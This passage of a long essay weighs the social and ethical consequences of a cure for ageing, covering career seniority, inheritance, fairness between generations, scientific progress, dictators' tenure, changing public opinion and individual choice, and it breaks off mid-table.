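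Longer careers may already have held back many younger workers. *Countries for Old Men* (Bianchi and Paradisi, 2025) reports that the share of Italian managerial posts held by people under 35 fell from 8% to 3% between 1996 and 2019, while the share held by people over 55 rose from 12% to 28%. Part of that change reflects an older workforce, but the paper also found that young workers fell furthest down the pay ranking in the firms that had aged most. *The Age Divide in the American Workplace* (Bianchi and Paradisi, 2026) reports that US workers over 50 earned about 35% more per week than workers under 30 in the late 1970s and 47% more in 2024. It adds that people cannot easily borrow against a promotion they expect at 55, so a slow start can delay buying a home or having children.

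Since the Italian losses disappeared in growing firms, young workers' prospects would depend heavily on whether firms grew. Bianchi and Paradisi cite research that attributes between a third and a half of the decline in American start-ups to slower growth in the supply of workers. A cure for aging would at first make the workforce grow faster, because hardly anyone would retire. If births then fell, workforce growth would slow again, and promotions to senior posts would slow just when the most people were waiting for them.

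### How long the queue would be

None of these reforms delayed retirement by more than a few years. To see what an eighty-year delay might do, suppose that births are constant, everyone starts work at 20 and retires at 60, and the oldest tenth of workers hold the senior posts. Then suppose the treatment raises the retirement age to 140, and the number of senior posts grows in proportion to the workforce.

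| | Age at promotion | Years in a senior post |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the treatment | 56 | 4 |
| Aged 56 when it arrives | 56 | 84 |
| Aged 50 when it arrives | 110 | 30 |
| Aged under 48 when it arrives, or born later | 128 | 12 |

Real firms do not promote strictly by age, but in this example people born later still spend a tenth of their careers in senior posts, just as people do now. They wait much longer for promotion and then keep the post for longer. The unfair advantage goes to those who were already senior when the treatment arrived, who keep their posts for 84 years. If the number of senior posts stayed fixed, nobody else would be promoted for eighty years.

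### Wealth and inheritance

Wealth is already concentrated among older people. *Wealth Inequality by Age in the Post‑Pandemic Era* (New York Fed, 2024) reports that in 2019, Americans under 40 were 37% of adults and held 4.9% of the country's wealth, while people over 54, a group of similar size, held 71.6%. It also reports that the gap has narrowed slightly since then. The share held by people over 70 has risen from 19% in 1989 to 31%, according to Federal Reserve data (Rogelberg, *Baby boomers have now ‘gobbled up’ nearly one-third of America’s wealth share*, 2026). Their share of the country's housing wealth has risen from 16.6% to 26% in two decades (American Banker, *Oldest Americans' share of real estate wealth at record high*).

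A smaller share of total wealth need not leave the young with less wealth. Economist Writing Every Day's *Average Wealth for Younger Generations Continues To Exceed Past Generations* (2026) reports that younger generations have more wealth on average than past ones did, although its data group everyone from 18 to 43 together. For most purchases, the amount a young person has matters more than their share of the total. The share also matters when they buy a house in a crowded city, because they have to outbid older buyers.

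People eventually inherit this wealth, but at increasingly older ages. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) in London expects people born in the 1960s to be 58 on average when their last surviving parent dies, and people born in the 1980s to be 64. It expects about a third of the younger group to be 70 or older by then. Inheritances are also growing. The IFS estimates that the median inheritance will be worth 8% of average lifetime earnings for those born in the 1960s and 14% for those born in the 1980s.

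If parents have children at 30 and die at 80, the children inherit at 50. If the parents live to 160, the children inherit at 130, or at 100 if the parents have them at 60 instead of 30. Cameron's "less often" is true only if people have children later, since a family that still has children at 30 will eventually pass on an estate every thirty years, though always to somebody very old. Before that, there would be a long pause, because the children of a property owner who is 60 when the treatment arrives would wait a hundred years to inherit instead of twenty.

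Savings that earn 3% a year above inflation and are left untouched grow to 1.8 times their original value between ages 60 and 80, and to 19 times by age 160. Even if incomes rose by 1.5% a year, the savings would more than quadruple relative to incomes over that century. Few people would leave their savings untouched for so long, however, and if many did, capital would become plentiful, which would lower its return and tend to raise wages. Land would stay scarce, though, because saving doesn't create more of it. The young could also earn for 120 years instead of 40, so an inheritance now worth 14% of lifetime earnings would be worth about 5%, and most of them could do without it.

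### Fair shares over a lifetime

Philosophers have mostly discussed fairness between ages in connection with medical care. Harris set out the fair innings argument in *The Value of Life* (1985), though he rejected it. It holds that everyone is entitled to a chance of reaching some reasonable age, perhaps 70, and that later years are a bonus that society may cancel to help others get that far. In *Intergenerational Equity* (1997), the health economist Alan Williams made this a matter of degree. He counted years adjusted for quality of health and gave more weight to treating people who were likely to fall short of a fair innings. This favoured the young, and also poorer people, because they tend to die earlier.

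If a fair innings remained 70 years when people could live to 160, society could treat more than half of every life as a bonus. If it rose to 160, dying at 80 would be as unfair as dying at 40 is now, and everyone would have a strong claim to the treatment. Raising it fits Williams's reasoning better, since his concern was people who get less than others. But a higher fair innings could still put older patients first while the drug was scarce. If the drug works equally well at any age up to 80, a 40-year-old can wait twenty years and still live to 160, but a 78-year-old can't wait that long.

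In *Setting Limits* (1987), Daniel Callahan, a founder of American bioethics, argued for a fixed age limit on publicly funded care that prolongs life. He thought that by their late seventies or early eighties most people have had the chance to raise a family, work and do most of what a life offers. Public medicine should help everyone reach that age, and afterwards should relieve suffering but not prolong life. He feared that without such a limit the old would have a claim to every new treatment. A treatment for ageing would be hard to fit into this scheme. A drug that people take at 50 to prevent a heart attack at 65 is well within his limit, even if it also keeps them alive at 130. The limit would save little money if people of 100 were healthy and paying taxes. And if they were starting second families, life's main opportunities would no longer be behind them.

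Norman Daniels, in *Am I My Parents' Keeper?* (1988), proposed thinking of the young and the old as stages of one life. Treating people differently by race leaves some worse off for good, whereas everybody who lives long enough passes through every age. So he asked how a prudent person who didn't know their own age would spread a fair share of resources over their whole life. When care is scarce, such a person might give up some life-prolonging treatment in old age to improve their chances of reaching it. Han and de Magalhães use a similar idea to defend research on ageing, arguing that someone who didn't know whether their best years would come early or late would want to protect their abilities throughout life.

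A prudent person budgeting for 160 years would probably set aside money for retraining at 70 and spend a smaller share on frailty. They would also be unlikely to choose the queue in the table, because twelve years of authority would surely be more useful as three four-year terms, starting at 45, 85 and 125, than all at once from 128.

Daniels's method justifies treating people of different ages unequally only if each generation lives under the same rules, which is why he distinguished age groups from birth cohorts. A person who waits until 128 for a senior post will never have an 84-year tenure herself, so she can't regard it as a stage of her own life. The advantage of people who were already senior when the treatment arrived is therefore the hardest to defend by his method.

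### Treated and untreated families

The discussion so far has been about a treatment that everyone receives. If it were expensive, people born later might inherit a division between families who had it and families who did not. Alexander Capron, an expert on health policy and ethics, makes this objection in Popular Science, and the bioethicist James Hughes replies that nobody has ever campaigned against chemotherapy because some patients cannot get it. That is a good reason not to ban the drug. But a cure for aging could let people keep earning and investing for another eighty years, which chemotherapy usually does not, and this could widen the division between families.

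Estate taxes would widen the gap. Suppose a 40% tax applies at every death, and two property owners are 60 when the treatment arrives. The untreated owner dies in year 20, her child in year 50 and her grandchild in year 80, so the tax takes 78% of the original fortune. The treated owner dies in year 100, and her family pays nothing until then.

Han and de Magalhães answer that prices fall, as they did for antibiotics and mobile phones, and that a drug everybody needs has an especially large market. This is more convincing for later generations than for the first. If the treatment takes thirty years to become cheap, many people who are now old will die without it, but a child born on the day it arrives will be only 30 when the price comes down. How far the price falls will depend on the treatment. A pill is cheap to copy once its patent expires, while a procedure that needs a specialist clinic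 every few years might stay expensive.

Low prices alone have not equalised lifespans. In *Ethik des langen Lebens* (2024), the medical ethicist Ehni points out that in many countries the gap in healthy life expectancy between richer and poorer people is larger than the seven years that some researchers hope to gain by slowing ageing. Much of that gap comes from education, work and living conditions. A cheap drug might reach the people these conditions harm, but only if they have a doctor to prescribe it. *The Desirability and Morality of Life Extension* (2022) therefore supports developing the treatment, provided societies distribute it fairly.

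### Whether voters would change the rules

Institutions could correct most of these problems. An annual wealth tax of about 1.7% would take the same share of wealth as a 40% estate tax every thirty years, and it would not depend on anyone dying. Han and de Magalhães suggest term limits as a substitute for mortality in politics, and companies could adopt them too. Bianchi and Paradisi oppose mandatory retirement because it removes capable people solely for their age, and would prefer firms to have senior staff train younger ones. Training would prepare younger staff for promotion but would not open up senior posts, which a limit on years in one post could do without forcing anybody out of work.

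Pensions would need the largest change, because retirement at 65 would no longer be affordable. But the voters who would have to approve the change would be much older than today's. If births stayed constant and everyone lived out the full span, the median voter would be 89 instead of 49, and people under 40 would make up 15% of the electorate instead of 35%.

Governments have raised pension ages before, though sometimes under unusual conditions. In Italy, an unelected cabinet of technocrats did it during a financial crisis, three weeks after taking office. The Dutch government made a smaller change by announcing it early and phasing it in. Employment law, by contrast, has made it easier for older people to keep their jobs. The United States abolished mandatory retirement for most workers in 1986, and most other rich countries have largely given it up.

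Older voters would not all have the same interests. In the seniority example, nine workers in ten are waiting for a senior post, including every 100-year-old, so a limit on tenure could win a large majority. It would become harder to pass as people got closer to a senior post, because someone who had waited a century for one would not want to abolish seniority just before getting it. Land taxes would be even harder to pass if most voters owned homes and expected to keep them for another seventy years. The best time to pass such rules would probably be before the treatment arrived, when voters were younger and nobody yet had an 84-year tenure to defend.

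## Whether slower replacement of generations would hold back progress

Someone who holds a senior post for 84 years can also spend those years defending the ideas they learned when young. The philosopher Christopher Gyngell (2015) argued in *The ethics of human life extension* that very long lives could make humanity less able to adapt. Genes and culture both change partly through the arrival of new people, and fewer would arrive if people lived longer and had fewer children. He thought this might make humanity more likely to go extinct, harm the institutions and practices that promote well-being, and slow moral progress.

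Gyngell and Julian Koplin restated the argument in *The rich are pouring millions into life extension research*, published in The Conversation. Even old people with sharp minds tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, so scientific and moral mistakes would last longer if people lived longer. Past societies accepted slavery and criminalized homosexuality, and people today are probably making serious moral mistakes too, including some nobody has noticed yet.

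The essay *Against immortality?* considers what would have happened if people had stopped ageing or dying of disease 100, 300, 1,000 or 3,000 years ago. Its author leans towards thinking that society would have been worse off. Green, in *Radical Life Extension*, favours life extension but suspects that slavery and votes for women would still be in dispute if people born 500 or 1,000 years ago were alive today. But people born 500 years ago would have had five centuries to change their minds, and how many would have done so is partly an empirical question.

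Gyngell's point about extinction is the hardest to assess. A society that changes slowly may respond badly to a new disease or a changing climate, but it may also be slower to invent weapons and pathogens that could kill everyone.

### Harmful mutations

The bioethicist Walter Glannon raised a different evolutionary worry in *Extending the Human Life Span* (2002). Natural selection removes a harmful mutation only if its carriers leave fewer descendants. Someone with a mutation that causes dementia at 80 may have as many children as anyone else, so mutations that do their harm late in life have accumulated. This is one of the main explanations for ageing. Glannon argued that genetic manipulation of ageing could, over many generations, shift most harmful mutations from later to earlier life. People in the distant future might then fall ill and die younger.

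This concern has some merit, because some genes are useful in youth and harmful in old age, and altering them to prevent the harm could also remove the benefit. But it is hard to see why selection against fatal childhood diseases would weaken. A child who dies at 8 leaves no descendants, whether other people become parents at 30 or at 60. If people had children later, selection would also start to remove mutations that cause harm in middle age. Biologists have bred longer-lived flies by letting only the old ones reproduce. *The Right and Wrong of Growing Old* (2012) goes further, arguing that worries about tampering with evolved functions can never count against slowing senescence, even if they count against altering other traits.

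A drug that left inherited genes alone would avoid the main problem Glannon raises. It could still protect carriers of harmful mutations from selection, as insulin does for people with diabetes, and so make later generations more dependent on medicine. Older fathers also pass on more new mutations, between one and two extra for each year of age. A child whose father was 60 instead of 30 might have around 50 more. But having children at 60 instead of 30 would also halve the number of generations per century, so mutations would build up in the population at about the same rate as now.

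### Scientists who died early

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. The economists Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They started with 12,935 leading American life scientists, about 5% of the field. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at an average age of 61. At least 185 of the deaths were sudden.

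They used an algorithm that groups papers by keywords, titles and abstracts, but not citations, to identify each scientist's narrow subfields. This gave them 3,076 subfields that had lost a star. They compared these with 31,142 subfields in which one of 5,809 other stars was still alive. They matched the two groups on the star's age and on the journal, year, number of authors and citation count of a paper the star had written. Before the deaths, publication trends were similar in both groups.

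Afterwards, the dead stars' collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison group, while scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Total output rose by about 5%, which could easily be due to chance. The outsiders' gain was greatest among the most influential work, with a 38% increase in papers in the top 1% by citations and no increase in papers in the bottom quarter. Most of these outsiders had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but brought in newer ideas from elsewhere.

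The stars do not seem to have kept anyone out deliberately. In the last five years of their lives, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge federal grant applications, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to compete with someone so eminent. The increase was larger where the star had been more heavily cited. It also tended to be larger where the star's collaborators had less influence over grants and journals, though not all of those differences were statistically significant.

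An eminent scientist's presence therefore affects who works on a subject and how, but it is much less clear whether longer careers would slow science as a whole. The counts leave out the star's own papers, so they do not measure the work lost when the star died. The outsiders' total output did not rise, because they published correspondingly less in other subfields. Most of them were established scientists, not young ones, so the star's absence mattered more than the arrival of a new generation.

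The age pattern is also the opposite of what Planck's remark would suggest. Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young, and for older ones it was small and uncertain. In a 2015 version of the paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long", but by 2019 they called the implications for social welfare ambiguous. A death also removes only one person from a system in which everyone else has a career of ordinary length, so we can't infer from it what would happen if all the stars stayed for another eighty years and outsiders had eighty more years to become stars.

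### Age and new ideas

Kuruc and Manley think science would advance faster, not slower, if scientists died later. A larger and richer world would employ more researchers, so older scientists would not be competing with younger ones for a fixed number of posts. They also attribute some of older scientists' inflexibility to brain ageing, which treatment would delay. Scientists train for so long that they have few years with both full knowledge and full mental vigour, and Kuruc and Manley estimate that twenty more healthy years would more than double that period. They suggest that whenever an able researcher declines at the usual age, science suffers a less visible version of the loss it suffered when the mathematician John von Neumann died in his early fifties.

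The point about the brain does not address Azoulay's findings, because the star's reputation deterred outsiders, and a cure would let a reputation last much longer. The growth in the number of posts addresses them better, because if there are more subfields, a newcomer who doesn't want to challenge a star in one can work in another.

Other research does link age to caution about new ideas. Haochuan Cui, Lingfei Wu and James Evans examined two centuries of publication records in *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (2022). As scientists aged, they cited older work, became less likely to redirect their fields and criticised emerging work more often. Fields with more older scientists also replaced their ideas more slowly. Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya found in *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* (2019) that young biomedical researchers were more likely to use recent ideas, especially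 when they worked with an experienced senior colleague.

Neither study can separate the effect of an ageing brain from the effect of having spent forty years on one theory, and a treatment would help only with the ageing brain. But Cui and colleagues found that scientists who changed fields or institutions, or who worked with younger people, aged more slowly in this sense. People with a century of work ahead would have more reason to change fields. Age may also matter less than Planck supposed. David Hull and colleagues (1978) found that age explained less than a tenth of the variation in how quickly British scientists accepted Darwin's theory of evolution.

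### When dictators die

A cure for aging might also give a tyrant another century in power. In *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) studied all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. They summarised the results in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* The same regime was still in power a year later in 87% of cases and five years later in 76%, compared with 43% and 32% after other kinds of exit, such as coups, revolts and term limits. When a leader's death brought down the regime, a new dictatorship followed 70% of the time. These percentages imply that only about three of the 79 deaths led to democracy within a year.

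The people around a dictator have usually done well under him, so when he dies they have good reason to agree on a successor quickly. Personalist regimes, which are built around one man, are more fragile, but only 22% of them collapsed after the leader's death, compared with 6% of regimes with strong institutions. Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) similarly reports that about 80% of personalist regimes survive the leader's death.

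Kuruc and Manley draw on this work and on Sarah Hummel's *Leader Age, Death, and Political Liberalization in Dictatorships* (2020) to argue that a dictator's death in office has almost no connection with a country's long-term prospects for better government. The one positive link in these studies held only in economically developed countries. Kuruc and Manley expect the higher incomes from longer healthy lives to do far more for political freedom than the deaths of dictators.

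But higher incomes may lead to democracy only after those deaths. The political scientist Daniel Treisman (2012) found that economic development leads to democracy over 10 to 20 years, but usually only after the incumbent leaves. In the short run, faster growth helps the incumbent stay. He also presents evidence that leaders become more conservative the longer they rule, and that newer ones are more willing to risk reform. Treisman notes that income per person in Spain quadrupled under Franco between 1939 and 1975, while the regime remained a brutal despotism. Within a few years of Franco's death, Spain was among the world's most democratic countries. If development usually leads to democracy only after a leader leaves, that would also explain why the positive link between deaths and liberalisation appeared only in developed countries.

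Comparing deaths with coups and revolts is not ideal either, since a revolt often is the fall of the regime. Measuring the effect of a dictator's death would require comparing what followed with what would have happened if the same dictator had lived. Jones and Olken (2003), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, came closer to this comparison by using the random timing of leaders' deaths. They found that economic growth tends to improve substantially after an autocrat dies, so a death can help people even when the regime survives it.

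How much longer a cure would keep dictators in power depends on how secure they are. Suppose an autocrat of 60 has a 10% chance each year of losing power by means other than death. He can expect about 9 more years in power if he would die at 80, and about 10 if he would live to 160. With a yearly risk of 2%, he can expect about 17 years if he would die at 80 and 43 if he would live to 160. Most dictators would therefore gain little from a cure, but the most secure would gain a great deal. These tend to be men who have already ruled for decades, and at that stage, according to Meduza, dying in office becomes the most common way for them to leave power.

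A cure might also change a leader's risk of losing office. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018), in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, connect chronic illness with leaders' chances of losing office, especially in autocracies, where a small group of supporters has to think about who will reward them next. A dictator who stayed healthy would not have this weakness. But *Alternation through Death* (2018) found in data on 160 countries that older dictators face fewer violent rebellions, apparently because their opponents can wait for them to die. If a dictator had a hundred years left to live, his opponents could not wait him out, and more of them might rebel, which could shorten some dictatorships and kill many people.

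### Changing minds and replacing generations

In democracies, the concern is less about rulers than about voters. Public opinion can shift because people change their minds or because new people take the place of those who die. To tell these apart, sociologists use surveys that have put the same question to fresh samples for decades, and they sort the answers by year of birth. If people born in the 1940s give different answers in 2010 from those they gave in 1990, some of them have probably changed their minds. In a simple case,

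**change in support = (share who remain × change in their support) + (share replaced × gap between newcomers and those they replace)**

Suppose a fifth of adults die between two surveys and an equal number come of age. Of those who died, 20% supported some reform, while 70% of the newcomers do. Among everyone else, support has risen from 40% to 45%. Overall support has therefore risen from 36% to 50%. Replacement accounts for 10 of those 14 points (a fifth of the 50-point gap between the newcomers and those who died), and people changing their minds accounts for the other 4.

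In 2019, *The Economist* applied this kind of analysis to eight questions from a long-running American survey. Replacement contributed more than changed minds on six of them, and about twice as much on average. The exceptions were gay marriage and the legalisation of marijuana. Glenn Firebaugh and Kenneth Davis (1988) found that changed minds and replacement both contributed to the decline in anti-Black prejudice between 1972 and 1984.

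Gay marriage shows how much opinion can change within people's lifetimes. Gallup found that 27% of Americans supported it in 1996 and 71% in 2023. About 45% of adults in 2023 had been too young for the 1996 survey. Even if all these younger adults were in favour, at least 47% of the older ones must have been too, so many people had changed their minds. Nicholas Danigelis, Melissa Hardy and Stephen Cutler (2007) found that Americans over 60 had also changed their views on a range of social questions, most often towards greater tolerance.

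Even if replacement causes two-thirds of the change in opinion, halving generational turnover would not permanently slow moral progress, at least in a simple model. Suppose births are constant, nobody changes their mind, and each year's newborns grow up slightly more enlightened than the last. When lifespans double, the share of adults who die each year halves, but the difference in outlook between them and the people who replace them doubles. These effects cancel, so opinion eventually changes as fast as before.

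If people lived to 160 instead of 80, the average age of adults would rise from 50 to 90, and public opinion would end up 40 years behind where it would otherwise have been. The delay would build up over the first 80 years after the treatment arrived, while generational replacement ran at half its former speed. If a third of the change in opinion came from people changing their minds, the final delay would be about 27 years.

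For somebody living in slavery, 27 years could be most of a life. The delay could also be longer, because young people learn their values from parents, teachers and employers. In a society with few young people, each generation might differ less from the one before. The delay could be shorter if brain ageing causes some of the stubbornness of old age, or if people with more years ahead of them were more willing to reconsider their views.

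New generations do not always have better values than old ones, either. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2015) found that Germans who grew up under the Nazis were more anti-Semitic than those born earlier or later, even half a century afterwards. Longer lives would have kept more of the older, less prejudiced Germans alive in the 1950s, but would also have kept the indoctrinated generation alive until well into the next century. Moral opinion can also change without older generations dying. *Moral Teleology* argues that social mechanisms, matched with the right institutions, consistently push societies towards moral improvement. Abolitionists, for example, won over many people who had grown up accepting slavery, and succeeded while some slaveholders were still alive.

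### A longer stake in the future

Longer-lived people would have the same selfish reason to support other long-term projects as they would to protect the climate. Kuruc and Manley expect such people to spend more on infrastructure and research. They also suggest that a long-lived population would be more likely to settle other planets, which might lower the risk of extinction, though they admit this is speculative.

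The best evidence that people invest more in their future when they expect to live longer comes from education. Between 1946 and 1953, Sri Lanka greatly reduced maternal deaths, which raised life expectancy for girls but not for boys. Seema Jayachandran and Adriana Lleras-Muney (2009) compared the two and found that each additional year of life expectancy raised girls' schooling by 0.11 years, or about 3%. Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey (2013) studied people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder that usually kills in middle age. Those who learned that they would have shorter lives completed less education and job training.

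A voter who accepts a carbon tax gets very little of the benefit, whereas a girl who stays at school gets most of it herself. Longer lives don't solve that problem, but they do change how much of the future voters expect to see. A median voter of 49 who will die at 80 has 31 years left. In the earlier example of 160-year lives, the median voter is 89 and has 71 years left. A sea wall that takes 40 years to pay for itself would be a bad investment for the first voter but a good one for the second.

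Green expects that people would take fewer risks if they had more years to lose. Someone who died in an accident at 40 would lose 120 years of life instead of 40. That might make people less willing to start wars, but also less willing to test an experimental vaccine or rebel against a dictator.

### Whether the indirect effects matter more

Matthew Barnett argued in *Effects of anti-aging research on the long-term future* (2020) that effects like these deserve as much attention as the longer lives themselves. He observed that most discussion of ageing research concerns the health of the people treated, but a cure would also change retirement, population, economic growth, inequality and how fast a society's values change. These changes could matter more than the health benefits for anyone who gives equal weight to people in the distant future. Barnett was unsure whether they would be good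 or bad on balance. He wanted social scientists to study them early, so that societies could prepare for a cure instead of simply welcoming or rejecting it.

The effects on values and politics would have to be very large, or permanent, to outweigh the direct benefit. A 27-year delay in changes to public opinion would affect every later generation, but so would eighty more years of healthy life, and people would still reach the better values eventually. The indirect effects would matter most if a cure permanently changed humanity's future, for example by letting one regime rule indefinitely or by making extinction more or less likely. There is the least evidence about these effects, because studies of scientists' deaths or changing opinions cannot measure them.

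Han and de Magalhães object to letting forecasts like these decide the question. They complain that weighing predicted benefits against feared harms has dominated the ethical debate about ageing. Their objection is most convincing when the forecasts are least reliable, as with guesses about the values of the 23rd century. A government would need better evidence than such a guess before it refused treatment to a patient who is ill now. The guess might still justify term limits, which would do little harm if it turned out to be wrong.

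## What a person should want for themselves

A woman offered the treatment could ask whether a longer life would be good for her, whether taking it would be wrong, and whether she should want everybody else to have it too, and the answers can differ. Similarly, someone can save half an hour by driving to work, and do nothing wrong, but still wish that her city had never filled up with cars. Singer and Blackford were partly answering different questions. Blackford began with a person who has good reason to want more happy years, while Singer asked whether scientists should develop the drug at all.

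### Whether the extra years would be good for her

If death is bad because it deprives people of good years, as the deprivation account holds, then more good years would benefit them. Leon Kass, a physician who later chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, disagrees in *L'Chaim and Its Limits* (First Things, 2001). He predicts boredom, and also argues that people take life seriously because they know their time is short, that they love beautiful things partly because such things pass, and that people who could not die could not nobly sacrifice their lives. He allows exceptions for people who want to understand the world, who can always use more time, and for the best friendships, which may keep growing.

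These are mainly arguments against never dying. Someone who expects to live to 160 still has a deadline, and if she dies for a cause at 40, she gives up more years than people do now. Kass knows that most advocates ask for only a few more years, but he replies that they have no principle for deciding how many. Ten more healthy years sound reasonable, and so do the ten after that, and in the end people turn out to want never to die. He may be right about what people will ask for, but this doesn't show that any of those decades would be bad for them. The same reasoning would have counted against raising life expectancy from 50 to 80.

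Susan Levin argues in *The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better* that neither Kass nor his opponents can know who is right. She relies on the philosopher Laurie Paul's idea of a transformative experience, one that people can't fully understand until they have had it and that may change what they care about. Becoming a parent is the usual example. Levin concludes that nobody could prudently choose to stop ageing. Her worry is reasonable for a single, irreversible decision to live for a thousand years, but it applies much less to a treatment that people renew every year, because a healthy woman of 79 has a fair idea of what being 80 will be like.

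The philosopher Larry Temkin worries less about how long people would live than about what their lives would contain. In Public Ethics Radio's *Larry Temkin on Extending Human Lifespans* (2008), he says that much of what matters most in human life lies in the bonds between parents and children, which would become rare if longer lives forced people to restrict births. He imagines someone 10,000 years old whose children were born 8,000 years ago. He doesn't object to another 5, 10 or 20 years, but doubts that the science would stop there.

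### Whether one person's choice makes a difference

Suppose she decides that the extra years would be good for her. Her choice alone won't stop any couple from having a child. But if billions of people make the same choice on a full planet, millions of births may never happen, or everyone may live in more crowded conditions. Kass mentions predictions that slower ageing would lead to a "tragedy of the commons", in which each person gains from her own choice but loses more from everyone else's. If each treatment gave its user 80 units of benefit but did the world 100 units of harm, spread thinly over everybody, each person would do better by taking it whatever the others did. But if everyone took it, each would end up 20 units worse off than if nobody had.

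*It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), by the philosopher Jonathan Glover, discusses the excuse that one person's share of a harm is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits each steal a different villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. When they begin to feel guilty, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every plate. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, but they all go as hungry as before. Glover thought each bandit was still responsible for his share of the total harm, one whole lunch.

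In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan argued that what matters is the chance of making a large difference. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25, and only one customer in 25 triggers a new order. A customer who doesn't know whether she is that one has a 1-in-25 chance of causing an order of 25 chickens, or one chicken on average.

The same reasoning would apply in a full country that allowed 1,000 births after every 1,000 deaths. If a woman postpones her death by eighty years, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the country will end that period one death short of its next batch of births, in which case 1,000 fewer people will have been born. On average, her choice prevents one birth during those eighty years. But few countries connect births to deaths in any way, and if nothing connects them, her choice prevents no births. Critics of Kagan make a similar point about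 chickens, arguing that real suppliers have so much slack that one customer may have almost no chance of changing an order.

Glover's reasoning fits crowding better. Suppose that on a full planet of 10 billion people, every 1% rise in population lowers everyone's standard of living by 0.3%. One more person takes too little from each of the others for anyone to notice, but for every year she lives, the losses add up to 30% of one person's standard of living. She gains a whole year of life. Even if she accepts full responsibility for the loss, the extra year may well be worth it, and she could make up for some of the loss through taxes. If Eden and Kuruc are right that more people make the average person richer, there is no loss to make up for.

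A person who takes the cure can't excuse herself by saying that one person makes no difference. But anyone who condemns her choice must first show that many such choices would do harm on balance. On a person-affecting view, preventing births wouldn't count towards that harm, because it harms nobody.

### Making way for children

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued that a cure for aging would do harm, in a 1991 lecture that appeared in Portuguese as *O fardo e a benção da mortalidade* (Jonas 2009). He used his friend Hannah Arendt's word "natality" for the fact that every human being arrives as a beginner in a world that others already know. Newcomers see things with fresh eyes and start where their elders stopped. They also differ from everyone before them, since sexual reproduction never produces the same person twice. Jonas thought that civilisation depended on this renewal and that the young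 can have a place only if the old die, which he thought holds more strictly as humanity nears the limits of the environment.

Jonas then imagined a person who accepts all this, is grateful to the earlier generations who made room for her, and would still like to be exempt from death. He set aside the objection that her wish is disloyal to other mortals, and replied that living forever would do her no good. A mind has limited room for memories, so she would have to either lose her past, and with it her identity, or live in the past and lose touch with the present. In old age, Jonas himself could still be moved by the art and poetry he had learned to love, but the art of the present had become foreign to him.

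Harris answers the point about memory by imagining that Methuselah becomes three successive people, A, B and C, and that C remembers nothing of A's life. A can still want to become B, who will remember being A, and B can want to become C. People also care about their grandchildren, who are different people from them. Jonas worries about a life without end, and he gives no reason to think that a mind would fill up by 160.

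Kass thinks the wish for a longer life is a failing. He calls it childish, narcissistic and hostile in principle to children, who are there to take their parents' place. He writes of the next generation that "if they are truly to flower, we must go to seed", and he reads the biblical command to be fruitful and multiply as a celebration of the life that comes after one's own. But many people want to live longer because of their children, and would use the time to help raise their great-grandchildren. And although everyone alive has benefited from the deaths of earlier generations, those generations had no treatment to refuse, so it is hard to see how anyone owes a debt for a benefit they did not choose to give.

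Harris wrote of "generational cleansing" when considering a society that made sure people died on time. He also considered a gentler method, in which doctors would switch off ageing in an embryo's cells and set it to restart at a fixed age, and he compared this to a slow-acting poison. Kass and Jonas propose nothing like this. They want people to accept the lifespan they have, and Jonas considers it a duty to fight early death everywhere. So Harris's charge does not apply to a woman who declines the treatment for herself. It has more force against a government that bans the treatment to make room for others. More asks why such a government would not also withhold ordinary medicine.

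In Kuruc and Manley's test, we imagine that people already age 20 years later than they really do. Those people would still die, so their lives would have a deadline and children would replace them. If Kass thinks their lifespan would be right for them because it was natural, he is no longer relying on the need for renewal. If renewal is what matters, he and Jonas should welcome a plan to make those people decline at 70 instead of 90, because it would bring in the young faster, but hardly anyone would welcome such a plan.

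People who expected to be healthy until 90 would have planned their marriages, careers and savings around it, so an earlier decline would wreck their plans. That is a good reason to oppose the earlier decline, but it is also a reason to oppose any other sudden change in lifespan, including an increase. It has little force if treatments improve gradually.

### Declining out of love

Moeller, Shorrocks and Lemna (2025), in *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, argue that a person could have good reasons to die at about 100 even if a pill taken at 25 would let her live as long as she liked. Their reasons concern love, by which they mean giving oneself for another person's good and being glad to do it. They think a professor who knows that her years and energy are limited can find a richer meaning in choosing to spend them on her students. Caring for people is also tiring in ways that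 a young body would not cure, and knowing when the effort will end can be a relief, as it is for a runner who knows the length of a race. The choice of 100 years may be arbitrary, but many people find meaning in marrying only one person even though they think that limit is arbitrary too.

The obvious reply is that she could take the pill and stop when she had had enough, but Moeller and colleagues answer that stopping would then be a judgment on the people she loved. They imagine someone of 225 telling a spouse of 190 years that death is now preferable to their life together.

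This is a real drawback, though anyone who files for divorce already makes a similar judgment. Moeller and colleagues also concede that most of their reasons would apply equally to someone who decided in advance to live to 200 or 300. To defend 100 in particular, they suggest she might expect to be worn out by then, or might want to spare society birth limits and a shortage of jobs for the young. Love can also be a reason to take the pill, because if her husband and friends have taken it, her death at 100 could leave them grieving for a century. The article makes a good case that declining is reasonable, and it does not claim that anyone has a duty to decline.

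### Davis's condition on having children

A person who wants a longer life without crowding out others could have fewer children. Davis would make this a legal condition of treatment. Under his Forced Choice policy, described in ORBITER, anyone who extended their life would have to accept a limit on how many children they had, while people who declined treatment could have as many as they wished. His projections, described earlier, led him to a limit of half a child per woman.

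A looser limit would be enough in the long run. Suppose everyone on the planet of 10 billion people with 125 million births a year takes a treatment that lets them live to 160. If couples who are not yet parents have one child instead of two, births fall to 62.5 million a year. The next generation can go back to two children per couple, and births will stay at 62.5 million.

| | No limit | One child per couple for one generation |
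|---|---|---|
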